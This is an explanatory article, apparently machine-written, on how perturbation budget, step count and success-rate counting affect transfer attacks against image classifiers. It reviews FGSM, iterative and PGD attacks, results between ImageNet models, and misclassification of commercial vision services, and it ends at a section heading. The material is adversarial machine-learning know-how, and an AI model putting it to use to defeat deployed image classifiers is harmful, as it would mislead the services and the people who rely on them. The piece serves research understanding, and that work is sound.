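# How perturbation budget and iteration count change adversarial transfer rates

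## What a transfer attack is and how its success is counted

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that an image classifier, a program that assigns pictures labels such as "hamster" or "washer", gets the label wrong. The change is often too faint for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) described this effect in deep neural networks and reported that a picture altered to mislead one network often misled another, even one that had a different number of layers or had learned from a different set of pictures.

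In a transfer attack, the attacker has full access to one classifier, the source model (many papers call it the surrogate), and uses it to search for an altered picture. The attacker then gives the picture to another classifier, the target model, without having seen its parameters. Whether the target model mislabels the picture depends on how large a change the attacker allows and how long the search runs. The success rate a paper reports also depends on which images the researchers counted.

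In one test, Szegedy and colleagues altered small handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to mislead a source model with two hidden layers of 200 units. A target model with two hidden layers of 100 units misread 20.3% of the altered digits. The average alteration had a root-mean-square size of 0.065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no mistakes in the target model, so the direction of the change explains the errors much better than its size does.

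### Why a picture made on one model misleads another

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced classifiers' weakness to small perturbations to the addition of many small changes across pixels. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε (epsilon), the sum grows most when every pixel with a positive weight goes up by ε and every pixel with a negative weight goes down by ε. The sum then grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute value of the weights. This growth scales with n, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

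An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. If every weight has size 0.1 and ε is 0.1, the weighted sum moves by 7.84. If the attacker had picked the directions at random, most of the small changes would have cancelled out, and the sum would typically have moved by about 0.28.

Adversarial examples transfer between two models with similar weights because a perturbation direction that works against one will work against the other. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, illustrates this with two very simple classifiers that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST and arrived at much the same weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks also resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial digits using a deep network and gave them to two shallow models. When the deep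 network and a shallow linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. With a shallow network of strongly nonlinear units, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all of the shared mistakes.

The idea that models all share one set of near-linear weights fits large networks less well. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. It found that the gradient directions of different models were orthogonal to each other, which is hard to reconcile with shared weights. The models' decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of possible images where a classifier's label changes, did line up. Two models can differ in the locally steepest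 direction and still place the boundary around "washer" in roughly the same place. The paper offers this only as a partial explanation of transfer.

### Untargeted attacks

A classifier f gives an image x the label f(x), and the correct label is y. An untargeted attack succeeds if it finds an image x* close to x that gets any wrong label, so that f(x*) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a particular wrong label y* in advance, and the attack succeeds only if f(x*) = y*. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer between models. Liu and colleagues found that it was easy to produce untargeted adversarial images that transfer, but that images made with the targeted methods available at the time almost never received the chosen label from another model.

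An untargeted attack can also succeed by causing only a minor error. ImageNet has separate categories for several breeds of sled dog, and an attack that makes the model mistake one breed for another scores the same as one that makes it mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

### One step, many steps, and a random start

All the attacks discussed here try to increase the loss J(x, y). For a classifier that outputs probabilities, this is normally the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label y, so the loss is high when that probability is low. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value in the image x increases.

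The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses that list once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here x is the original image, x^adv is the altered one, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0. Each pixel value therefore moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss, except in the rare case where its gradient is exactly zero. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 16 means 16/255 of the range. For a two-class linear model, the formula gives the most damaging image within the budget. For a deep network, it relies on a guess that the gradient at x still points the right way at a distance ε from x.

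Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single leap with small steps and a fresh gradient at each one:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y))\}$$

The basic iterative method, also called I-FGSM (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019), changes a picture in steps. The picture after t steps is x_t. The step size α (alpha) is the distance a pixel value moves in one step, and the iteration count T is the number of steps the attacker takes. With one step of size ε, the method is the same as FGSM.

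Clip keeps the picture within the rules after every step. For each pixel value it computes

$$\min\{255,\ x+\epsilon,\ \max\{0,\ x-\epsilon,\ x'\}\}$$

where x' is the value that the step proposes and x is the original. Take a budget of 16. A pixel that started at 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116, and if a step proposes 118, clipping returns 116. A pixel that started at 250 may only range from 234 to 255, since no image file holds a value above 255. Clipping at every step, instead of once at the end, means that the attack always takes its next gradient at a picture it would be allowed to submit.

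Together, ε, α and T determine the attack, and researchers set them differently. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. For a budget of 16 that is 20 steps, so a pixel value can move the wrong way twice and still reach the edge of the budget. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) set α to ε/T, which gives steps of 1.6 for a budget of 16 and ten iterations. A pixel value then can't exceed the budget, but it reaches the edge only if all ten steps go in the same direction. (The paper's own attack, MI-FGSM, steps along an accumulated sum of past gradients.) Two papers can therefore both report results for "I-FGSM at ε = 16" that come from rather different searches.

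Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the third name that a reader will meet. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update almost exactly as above, with a projection in place of the clipping. A projection returns the nearest point that the rules allow. Some descriptions present this as a difference from I-FGSM, among them *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), but when the budget is a limit on each pixel value the nearest allowed point is just the clipped one. The real difference is the start. PGD as that paper describes it begins from

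$$x_0 = x + U(-\epsilon, +\epsilon)$$

where U draws a separate random number between −ε and +ε for every pixel value. The label is a loose one, though, since Mądry and colleagues also describe the multi-step form of FGSM as essentially PGD, with no mention of a random start in the formula.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The final loss was nearly the same every time, but the end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget. An attacker who looks only at the source model's loss therefore has many different images that seem equally good, and can't tell from that loss which of them will work on a different model.

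### How visible a budget of 4, 8 or 16 is

| Budget ε | Share of the 0–255 range | Where a mid-grey value of 128 may end | Steps under Kurakin and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 124 to 132 | 5 |
| 8 | 3.1% | 120 to 136 | 10 |
| 16 | 6.3% | 112 to 144 | 20 |

Kurakin and colleagues kept the budget at 16 or below in most of their experiments because such changes "are only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)". They judged this by looking at the images themselves and did not test it with viewers. The organisers of a 2017 contest in adversarial attacks and defences, which Dong and colleagues won on the attacking side, set budgets from 4 to 16, and 16 has remained a common choice in ImageNet transfer experiments. At 128, FGSM distorts images so much that people cannot recognise them either. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*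 (2016), the manual of a widely used attack library, explains that a larger ε makes a wrong label more likely but also makes the tampering easier for a human to spot.

The budget is only a maximum, so attacks with the same ε can produce images that look quite different. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, which looks like coarse static over the photograph. Kurakin and colleagues found that iterative attacks produced finer patterns at the same ε, with some pixels changed by less than the maximum. Budgets also do not carry over between kinds of image. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST digits with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 64 on the scale used above. They justified this on the ground that a digit is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read it easily, but a budget of 64 would be unacceptable for a photograph.

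### Three ways to count

After an attacker alters a batch of images using the source model and the target model labels them, the researcher has to choose the numerator and denominator of the success rate.

The conditional transfer rate is the share of images that fool the target model among those that fooled the source model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed it in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* from 1,000 randomly sampled ImageNet images. They kept those that the source model labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, then measured how many of these the target model got wrong. This matches an attacker who tests each image on the source model and discards the failures before sending any to the target. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) calls the same ratio the "untargeted transfer rate" and plots it separately from the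 plain error. The 2016 procedure does not check whether the target model labelled the clean images correctly, so a few of the counted transfers may be images it would have mislabelled anyway.

The target error rate is the share of all altered images that the target model misclassifies, whether or not they fooled the source model. Kurakin and colleagues also reported this rate, in an appendix, and matched it to an attacker who alters all available images to cause as many errors as possible. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) measured it over 10,000 random test images. The rate doesn't separate errors caused by the attack from errors the target already makes. Inception v3, the Google network used in many of these studies, labels 78.4% of clean ImageNet validation images correctly, so its error rate without an attack is 21.6%. A target error rate of 30% is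 therefore a modest effect against Inception v3, though it would be a large one against a model that made no errors on clean images.

The reported success rate also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Under top-1 scoring, the classifier's first choice must be right, while under top-5 the correct label need only be among its first five. Tramèr and colleagues used Inception v3 to make adversarial images with a one-step attack towards the label that model rated least likely, then tested them on Inception v4. Inception v4's error rate on the same images was 39.2% under top-1 scoring and 14.9% under top-5.

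The third method removes the floor before the attack starts by keeping only images that every model in the study labels correctly when clean. The researcher attacks all of them and reports the share that the target model then gets wrong. Dong and colleagues picked 1,000 such images for seven models and called this share the success rate. Liu and colleagues picked 100 for five models and reported the share that the target model still gets right, so a lower number means better transfer. When they made images on one ResNet with an optimisation method and tested them on another, the second network still labelled 13% correctly, which is 87% success by Dong and colleagues' measure. The percentages in the two papers are not comparable even after this conversion, because Liu and colleagues' images had an average root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, more than any attack with a per-pixel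 budget of 16 can produce.

Filtering removes every image that at least one model in the study misclassifies. The remaining images tend to be easier, and the sample changes with the choice of models.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. An attacker has 1,000 images that both models label correctly when clean, so the second and third methods agree. The attacker alters each image twice, once with a one-step attack and once with an iterative attack. No image fools only the target model.

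| | One-step attack | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Images attacked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Images that fool the source model | 650 | 990 |
| Images that fool both models | 364 | 455 |
| Conditional transfer rate | 56% | 46% |
| Share of all images that fool the target model | 36.4% | 45.5% |

The one-step attack transfers better by ten points when measured by the conditional rate, but the iterative attack is ahead by nine points when measured as a share of all images. Both figures are correct. The rankings differ because the iterative attack fools the source model on 340 more images, all of which count in the denominator of its conditional rate.

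An iterative attack can have a lower conditional transfer rate than a one-step attack even if it does at least as well on every image. Suppose the one-step attack fools the source model on 650 images, and 364 of those also fool the target model, a rate of 56%. The iterative attack has the same results on those 650 images, but it also fools the source model on 340 others, 91 of which fool the target. Only 27% of the additional 340 transfer, presumably because those images were harder to attack to begin with, so the conditional rate falls to 46%. With these counts, the iterative attack fools the target on more images in total as long as its conditional rate stays above 36.8%, which is 364 divided by 990.

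Which count is more relevant depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker with many pictures but few chances to submit them can choose the ones more likely to work, so the 56% is more relevant. The 45.5% is more relevant to an attacker who must get particular pictures past the target model, or who alters every picture that passes through.

Published experiments show the same effect. When Kurakin and colleagues counted success both ways in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method shrank once the denominator included every attacked image. Their earlier physical-world study has a more striking case, although it used Inception v3 as both source and target model. They printed adversarial images with a budget of 16, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs. On about 100 randomly chosen images, the classifier mislabelled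 63.6% of the photographs for FGSM and 51.0% for the iterative attack. The floor, measured on photographs of the matching clean prints, was 20.2% and 27.1%. They then repeated the test using only images on which the attack had already succeeded digitally with high confidence. FGSM's rate rose to 94.9%, and the iterative attack's fell to 40.0%.

The gap between the two attacks grew from about 13 points to about 55 when the researchers changed which images they included. The iterative attack unexpectedly did worse on hand-picked successes than on random images. The researchers thought that iterative attacks often get their very high confidence from subtle adjustments between pixels, and that printing and photographing the image destroys these adjustments.

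## The early finding that one-step attacks transfer better

Kurakin and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than one-step attacks. Most of the paper concerns adversarial training, a defence in which developers mix adversarial images into a classifier's training data so that it learns to label them correctly. The team also measured transfer to find out what an attacker with no access to a model could do to it. Over the next few years, other groups found much the same on more models, and researchers based both attacks and defences on the finding.

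### The 2016 experiment

The team trained four ImageNet classifiers from scratch. Models A and B were both Inception v3 and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Model C was Inception v3 with ELU units, a smoother kind of artificial neuron than its usual ReLU units. Model D was Inception v4, a larger successor. The team used a source model to alter each of 1,000 random test images with a budget of 16, then had all four models label the results.

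They did this with three attacks. FGSM moved pixel values by 16 in a single step. The basic iterative method took 20 steps of size 1. The iterative least-likely-class method also took 20 steps of size 1, but with a different goal. It first finds y_LL, the label to which the source model gives the lowest probability for the clean image, and then lowers the loss for that label:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t, y_{LL}))\}$$

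If a source model gives "submarine" the lowest probability for a photograph of a hamster, the attack's 20 steps push the picture towards "submarine". The team still counted any wrong label as a success, as they did for the other two attacks.

These are the results with A as the source model and B as the target.

| Model A to model B, budget 16 | FGSM | Basic iterative | Iterative least-likely-class |
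|---|---|---|---|
| Source model's error on the altered images, top-1 | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| Conditional transfer rate, top-1 | 56% | 46% | 13% |
| Conditional transfer rate, top-5 | 50% | 15% | 8% |
| Target error rate, top-1 (about 22% on clean images) | 52% | 51% | 32% |
| Target error rate, top-5 (about 6% on clean images) | 28% | 17% | 12% |

The paper's main finding comes from the conditional rates, which it reports in the main text. By this measure, FGSM transferred best, followed by the basic iterative method and, far behind, the least-likely-class method. This order held for all twelve pairs of different models. FGSM's top-1 lead over the basic iterative method averaged about 15 points. It was smallest, at 10 points, for the pair in the table and largest, at 21 points, for images made on B and tested on D.

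In the target error rates, which were in an appendix, FGSM's ten-point lead for A and B shrinks to one point, too small to distinguish from chance on 1,000 images. The lead shrinks because the iterative attack fooled the source model more often, as in the earlier invented example. Model A mislabels about 22% of clean images. If it also mislabels those after the attack, FGSM added about 43 new errors per 100 images and the basic iterative method about 56. Multiplying these by the conditional transfer rates gives about 24 images per 100 that fooled both models with FGSM and about 26 with the iterative attack.

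Kurakin and colleagues wrote that the error rates behaved in the same way as the transfer rates. This is true of the order of the attacks, since FGSM stayed ahead of the basic iterative method on all twelve pairs. The size of the lead fits their description less well. It averaged under 5 points and ranged from 1 point to 10, with the largest lead for images made on C and tried on D.

The top-5 results are more favorable to FGSM. Its images pushed the correct label out of model B's top five guesses 28% of the time, against 17% for the basic iterative method, and it led by 6 to 12 points on every pair. Subtracting the top-5 errors from the top-1 errors shows that model B ranked the correct label second to fifth for 34% of the iterative images, compared with 24% of the FGSM images. So the iterative attack caused about as many mistakes on model B as FGSM did, but they were milder.

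For the same two models and the same altered images, FGSM leads by 35 points when measured by the conditional top-5 rate and by 1 point when measured by the top-1 target error rate.

### What the least-likely-class result can and cannot show

The 13% for the least-likely-class method seems to be the strongest evidence against iterative attacks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of iteration. The comparison with FGSM changes both the number of steps (from 1 to 20) and the objective. FGSM pushes an image away from its correct label in whatever direction works. The least-likely-class method is a targeted attack, though it is scored as an untargeted one, and it pushes the image toward one particular wrong label, usually one unrelated to the picture.

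The basic iterative method helps separate the effect of the objective from that of the number of steps, because it uses FGSM's objective with the other method's 20 steps. Going from FGSM to the basic iterative method lowers the transfer rate by 10 points (56% to 46%). Switching the objective while keeping the 20 steps lowers it by another 33 (46% to 13%). By this comparison, most of the drop comes from the objective.

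The split between the effects of extra steps and the new objective depends on which change is made first. The one-step least-likely-class images that Tramèr and colleagues made on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 39.2% of the time. In the 2016 appendix, Inception v4's error rates on images from model A were 45% for FGSM, 42% for the basic iterative method and 27% for the iterative least-likely-class method. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different test images and different copies of the models. Switching to the least-likely-class objective seems to lower the error rate by about 6 points in a one-step attack and 15 points in a 20-step attack. Extra steps seem to reduce transfer much more when the attack aims for a particular class, which fits Liu and colleagues' observation that targeted images almost never get their chosen label from another model.

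The fair test of iteration in the 2016 paper is therefore to compare FGSM with the basic iterative method. FGSM leads by 1 to 21 points under top-1 scoring and by 6 to 36 under top-5, depending on the pair and the count.

Kurakin and colleagues noticed that, of the three attacks, FGSM fooled its source model least often but transferred best, while the attack that fooled its source model more than 99% of the time transferred worst. They suggested that success on the source model and transferability might be inversely related, possibly because iterative methods overfit to one network's parameters. They said they had not looked into it further.

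### Repetitions on other ImageNet models

Tramèr and colleagues, two of whom had also written the 2016 paper, tested their own defended classifiers in 2017 with 20 transferred attacks. They ran five methods, including FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD, on three source models not used in the defence and on all three together. The FGSM attacks were the strongest, ahead of the iterative ones.

A randomised one-step attack first moves each pixel value up or down at random by half the budget, then takes one gradient step with the other half. Adding this random step to the least-likely-class attack raised Inception v3's error on its own adversarial images from 69.6% to 80.0%. But when the images were made on undefended classifiers, the random step lowered the error of other models by one to five points. Extra iterations can't explain this drop, because the attack still uses only one gradient. One possible cause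 is that the two half-steps cancel when they point in opposite directions, which leaves about half of the pixel values where they began. PGD also has a random start, so a comparison between FGSM and PGD may mix the effect of the start with the effect of the steps.

Dong and colleagues gave the most detailed early comparison, using ten I-FGSM steps at a budget of 16 on their 1,000 filtered images. Each cell below gives the percentage of images that fooled the model, first for FGSM and then for I-FGSM. The three defended models were trained with adversarial images made on other networks, following Tramèr and colleagues' method.

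| Source model | Source itself | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 | Defended v3 (3 models) | Defended v3 (4 models) | Defended Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 72.3 / 100.0 | – | 28.2 / 22.8 | 26.2 / 19.9 | 25.3 / 16.2 | 11.3 / 7.5 | 10.9 / 6.4 | 4.8 / 4.1 |
| Inception v4 | 61.0 / 99.9 | 32.7 / 35.8 | – | 26.6 / 24.7 | 27.2 / 19.3 | 13.7 / 7.8 | 11.9 / 6.8 | 6.2 / 4.9 |
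| Inception-ResNet v2 | 55.3 / 99.6 | 32.6 / 37.8 | 28.1 / 20.8 | – | 25.8 / 22.8 | 13.1 / 8.9 | 12.1 / 7.8 | 7.5 / 5.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 72.9 / 98.6 | 35.0 / 26.7 | 28.2 / 22.7 | 27.5 / 21.2 | – | 14.6 / 9.3 | 13.2 / 8.9 | 7.5 / 6.2 |

FGSM has the higher transfer rate in 22 of the 24 transfers. On the twelve that involve no defended model, it leads by 4.4 points on average, nearly the same as the average lead in the 2016 appendix. The match is partly luck, since the models, image samples and step counts all differ. But both averages are calculated over every attacked image, and both are far below the 15-point average in the 2016 main text.

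I-FGSM transfers better than FGSM in two cases, from Inception v4 to Inception v3 (35.8% against 32.7%) and from Inception-ResNet v2 to Inception v3 (37.8% against 32.6%). In the reverse direction, FGSM transfers better from Inception v3 to both models. Inception v3 isn't generally more vulnerable to iterative attacks either, since FGSM beats I-FGSM by more than eight points when the images come from ResNet-152. In both exceptions, the source model is a later and larger relative of the target. This may explain them, but with only two cases that is a guess at best.

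A bigger exception comes later in the same paper, when Dong and colleagues computed each adversarial image on three source models at once. They averaged the models' logits (the raw scores that a network turns into probabilities), attacked the average, and tested the images on a fourth model. The budget was still 16, and I-FGSM still took ten steps.

| Unseen target model | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
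| Inception v3 | 45.7% | 72.1% |
| Inception v4 | 39.9% | 61.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.9% | 43.5% |

I-FGSM won all four comparisons, by as much as 26 points. With six source models and 20 steps, it also beat FGSM against each of the defended models, though more narrowly, for example by 18.7% to 15.0%. So by the end of 2017, published evidence already showed that the advantage of one-step attacks depended on using a single source model. The paper presented these results mainly as support for its own attack, MI-FGSM, which beat both, and the reversal between FGSM and I-FGSM got little attention.

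### Eighteen models, and a claim about the number of iterations

In the widest academic test, *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), Su, Zhang and colleagues attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers from seven design families. They tested the images made on each classifier against the other 17, giving 306 pairs. Their transfer rate counted every adversarial image, including those that had failed on the source model, so dropping failed images from the denominator can't explain FGSM's lead here.

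Su and colleagues ranked the untargeted attacks from most to least transferable as FGSM, I-FGSM, EAD-L1 and C&W, with ties allowed. EAD-L1 and C&W are optimisation attacks, which look for a small change that causes an error instead of using all of a fixed perturbation budget. They reported the results as 18-by-18 grids of percentages and based the ranking on the overall pattern, so there is no single figure for FGSM's lead.

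They also reported that I-FGSM transfers better when it runs for fewer iterations. This extends the 2016 result, which compared one step with twenty but left open what happens in between. It also makes FGSM, the one-iteration case, look like the end of a trend.

Two features of the set-up limit what the iteration result can show. Su and colleagues set the step size to the budget divided by the number of iterations, so halving the iterations doubled the step, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer iterations from that of larger steps. Later critics of the early finding focused on step size. The budgets were also very large. I-FGSM ran at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 26, 51 and 77 on the 0–255 scale, where 16 was the common choice.

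The grids also show that transfer depends on how closely the models are related. At the largest budget, I-FGSM images transferred at rates close to 100% between ResNets of different depths, among DenseNets, and between the two VGG networks. Rates to other families could be much lower.

The ranking applies only to untargeted attacks. When Su and colleagues targeted a randomly chosen wrong label, FGSM succeeded less than 3% of the time even on the source model, and a larger budget lowered its success rate. I-FGSM did well on all 18 source models with only ten iterations.

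### Commercial image services

All of these tests used research models trained on the same public dataset. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer to four commercial services whose models and training data are private: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They sent each service 200 images altered in 180 different ways by combining nine attacks with various source models. The tasks were recognising objects and labelling faces as male or female, though Google's service didn't offer the second.

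Scoring was awkward because each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and its vocabulary differs from ImageNet's. For "baseball", a service might return "sports" or "sphere". The team wrote a dictionary of acceptable labels for each category and ignored labels below a confidence threshold, which was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for the other two. They counted an image as misclassified if no acceptable label remained, and calculated the misclassification rate over every image they sent.

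The budget was 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, about 26 out of 255. PGD took ten steps, and Mao and colleagues removed its random start to compare it directly with FGSM. They fitted a regression to estimate how much each choice adds to the misclassification rate when the other choices are averaged out. The figures below are percentage points above a baseline attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image.

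| Task and source models | FGSM | PGD | One-step least-likely-class | Iterative least-likely-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, ResNet sources | +7.3 | +0.3 | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| Objects, VGG sources | +20.2 | +4.8 | +15.8 | +2.4 |
| Women's faces labelled male, ResNet sources | +9.2 | +5.6 | +7.0 | +3.0 |
| Men's faces labelled female, ResNet sources | +7.0 | +4.7 | +5.2 | +2.2 |

The one-step version transfers better than the iterative version in every row, for both objectives. A seven-point gain is large here, since the average misclassification rate on the object task ranged from about 6% on Aliyun to 23% on Google. The least-likely-class columns also change only the number of steps while holding that objective fixed, a comparison missing from the 2016 tables. With ResNet sources, the objective made almost no difference, unlike in 2016. One possible reason is that these source models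 had only ten categories, so the least likely label was never as different from the true one as it could be among a thousand.

Adding a random step to FGSM eliminated its advantage with ResNet sources (from +7.3 to 0.0) and more than half of it with VGG sources. This agrees with the 2017 result for the randomised attack.

Mao and colleagues concluded that the most transferable information is probably the gradient at the original image. FGSM uses only that gradient, while an iterative attack goes on to pick up details specific to the source model. But another of their findings suggests a simpler explanation, that FGSM makes larger changes overall. They measured the size of each change by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all the pixels. Misclassification had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 norm, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any single pixel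 value. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, so its L2 norm is about as high as the budget allows. The team defended their use of ten PGD steps by noting that the iterative attacks all reached the edge of the budget, but that only means that some pixels did.

To check, they dropped the gradient and changed every pixel value by 0.1 up or down at random, redrawing the noise until the source model made a mistake or they had tried 1,000 times. Google misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu 36.7%, Aliyun 25.4% and AWS 16.5%. For FGSM from plain ResNet sources, the regression's coefficients add up to about 31%, 27%, 14% and 15%, in the same order, so full-size random noise did at least as well as the best one-step attacks from those models.

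This seems at odds with Szegedy and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits, where random noise had no effect. The scoring probably accounts for some of the difference. An image counted as misclassified if the service became less confident and the right answer fell below the threshold, which heavy noise can cause without making the image look like something else. The team testing the services also acknowledged that even a budget of 0.1 leaves visible noise, and called their experiments a stress test. Even so, the result makes it hard to credit FGSM's lead over PGD on these services entirely to a better direction. Some of the lead, perhaps most, may come from the size of the change.

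### What researchers did with the finding

Kurakin and colleagues concluded in 2016 that one-step methods were attackers' best choice against a model they couldn't see inside. They also said the weak transfer of iterative attacks gave defenders "indirect robustness against black box adversarial attacks".

That second lesson mattered because the defence failed against iterative attacks. Adversarial training with one-step images raised Inception v3's accuracy on such images from 29.5% to 73.9% at a budget of 16. Against the iterative least-likely-class method, the defended model got only 1.5% right, compared with 0.7% for an undefended one, and against the basic iterative method it did slightly worse than the undefended model. An attacker who had the model's parameters could still fool it easily. But if iterative images didn't transfer between models, an attacker without the parameters would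 have to use one-step attacks, which the model could now resist.

Tramèr and colleagues tested that reasoning a year later and found that it failed. The defended Inception v3 misclassified 22.0% of clean images, 26.6% of one-step adversarial images made on the model itself, and 36.3% of those made on an ordinary Inception v4. The transferred attack worked better than the direct one because adversarial training had made the defended model's loss curve sharply around each training image, so its gradient pointed in directions that were unhelpful to an attacker. An attacker who makes the images on a different model doesn't use that gradient.

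The belief that the model could resist one-step attacks was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues did not overturn the belief that iterative attacks transfer poorly, and they continued to rely on it. Their improved defence was also weak against iterative attacks from someone with full access, but they argued that, for attackers without that access, such attacks matter only to the extent that they transfer. The defence did well against transferred attacks. The worst of the 20 raised the error of their best model from 20.2% to 27.0%, and the model came first among 70 entries in the first development round of the 2017 contest.

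Attackers in that contest did not have to follow the 2016 advice. Dong and colleagues saw the trade-off between fooling the source model and transferring to other models as a fixable flaw in the usual iterative update. Their winning untargeted entry ran ten steps of MI-FGSM against eight source models at once.

One-step attacks still kept their reputation for some time. In 2022, Mao and colleagues advised anyone testing a service against transfer attacks to "use FGSM first". They based this advice on tests of nine attacks, which did not include MI-FGSM, and they computed each adversarial image on a single source model.

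## How transfer grows with the perturbation budget

Researchers disagree much less about how the budget affects transfer than about whether one-step or iterative attacks transfer better, a comparison most tests made at a fixed budget of 16. Kurakin and colleagues found that all three of their attacks transferred better as ε rose, and noted that this gives attackers a reason to choose a larger ε. Later sweeps found the same trend. It is harder to say how fast transfer grows, and how much of the growth comes from the budget itself, because researchers usually changed other settings along with it.

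### Why a longer move fools more models

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifier shows the mechanism. FGSM shifts its weighted sum by εmn, for n pixels with weights of average size m. Suppose a second linear classifier, the target, also has weights of size m. Wherever the two models' weights have the same sign, the changed pixel pushes the target's sum the way the attacker wants, by εm. Wherever the signs differ, it pushes the sum back by εm. If the signs agree on a share p of the pixels, the target's sum moves by

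$$\epsilon m n (2p - 1)$$

The target moves as far as the source when the signs agree on every pixel (p = 1), and does not move when they agree on only half, because the pixels' effects cancel.

Suppose two linear models classify a 784-pixel MNIST digit using weights of size 0.1, and the weights have the same sign in both models on 60% of the pixels. If the weighted sum has to move by 3 to change the label in either model, an attack computed on the source changes the source's label at an ε of about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the target's at about 0.19. Between those two budgets, the attack succeeds on the source but doesn't transfer. A larger ε moves the image further in the same direction, far enough to cross the target's boundary too, even though that direction is a poor one for the target.

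Images lie at different distances from the decision boundary, so the success rate at a given ε is the share of images that a perturbation of that size pushes across it. In this simple model, the target's curve has the same shape as the source's but is stretched fivefold along the budget axis. The target's success rate is therefore still rising after the attack fools the source on every image.

This can hold even though Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of large networks are orthogonal. Orthogonal directions correspond to agreement on half of the pixels, but a tiny excess of agreement adds up over the 268,203 pixel values in a 299 by 299 colour picture. If the signs agree on 50.5% of them, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.01, which looks like zero in most plots, but the target's sum still moves by about 2,680εm. Random noise of the same size would typically move it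 by about 520εm.

In principle, a larger budget never hurts the attacker, since every image allowed under a budget of 4 is also allowed under a budget of 16. A particular attack can still get worse, because a deep network's decision boundaries are curved. FGSM always uses the full budget, so it may step past an image that would have fooled the model and end at one that doesn't.

### From 8 to 16 between two copies of one network

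Kurakin and colleagues varied the perturbation budget for attacks transferred between their two separately trained copies of Inception v3. When the budget rose from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source model increased by less than 1% for each attack, while the number that also fooled the target increased by more than 20%.

The conditional transfer rate depends on both counts. Its denominator hardly changed, so the rate must have risen by at least 19% relative to its earlier value. At a budget of 16, FGSM's rate between these two models was 56% in one direction and 58% in the other, so at a budget of 8 it can't have been above about 49%. The near-constant denominator also avoids the counting problem that affects comparisons between attacks. The paper found the same pattern in the target error rate.

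The source model had little accuracy left by then. The table gives the top-1 error of an undefended Inception v3 on adversarial images made from all 50,000 ImageNet validation images using that same model.

| Attack on the model itself | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step least-likely-class | 21.6% | 69.2% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Basic iterative | 21.7% | 68.6% | 71.9% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
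| Iterative least-likely-class | 21.7% | 76.7% | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.3% |

At a budget of 2, which is invisible in most photographs, the two weaker attacks already had nearly their full effect on the source model. An attacker who measured only that effect would see no reason to go above 4 or 8. Going higher helps only against the target model.

### From 1 to 40 on a more distant target

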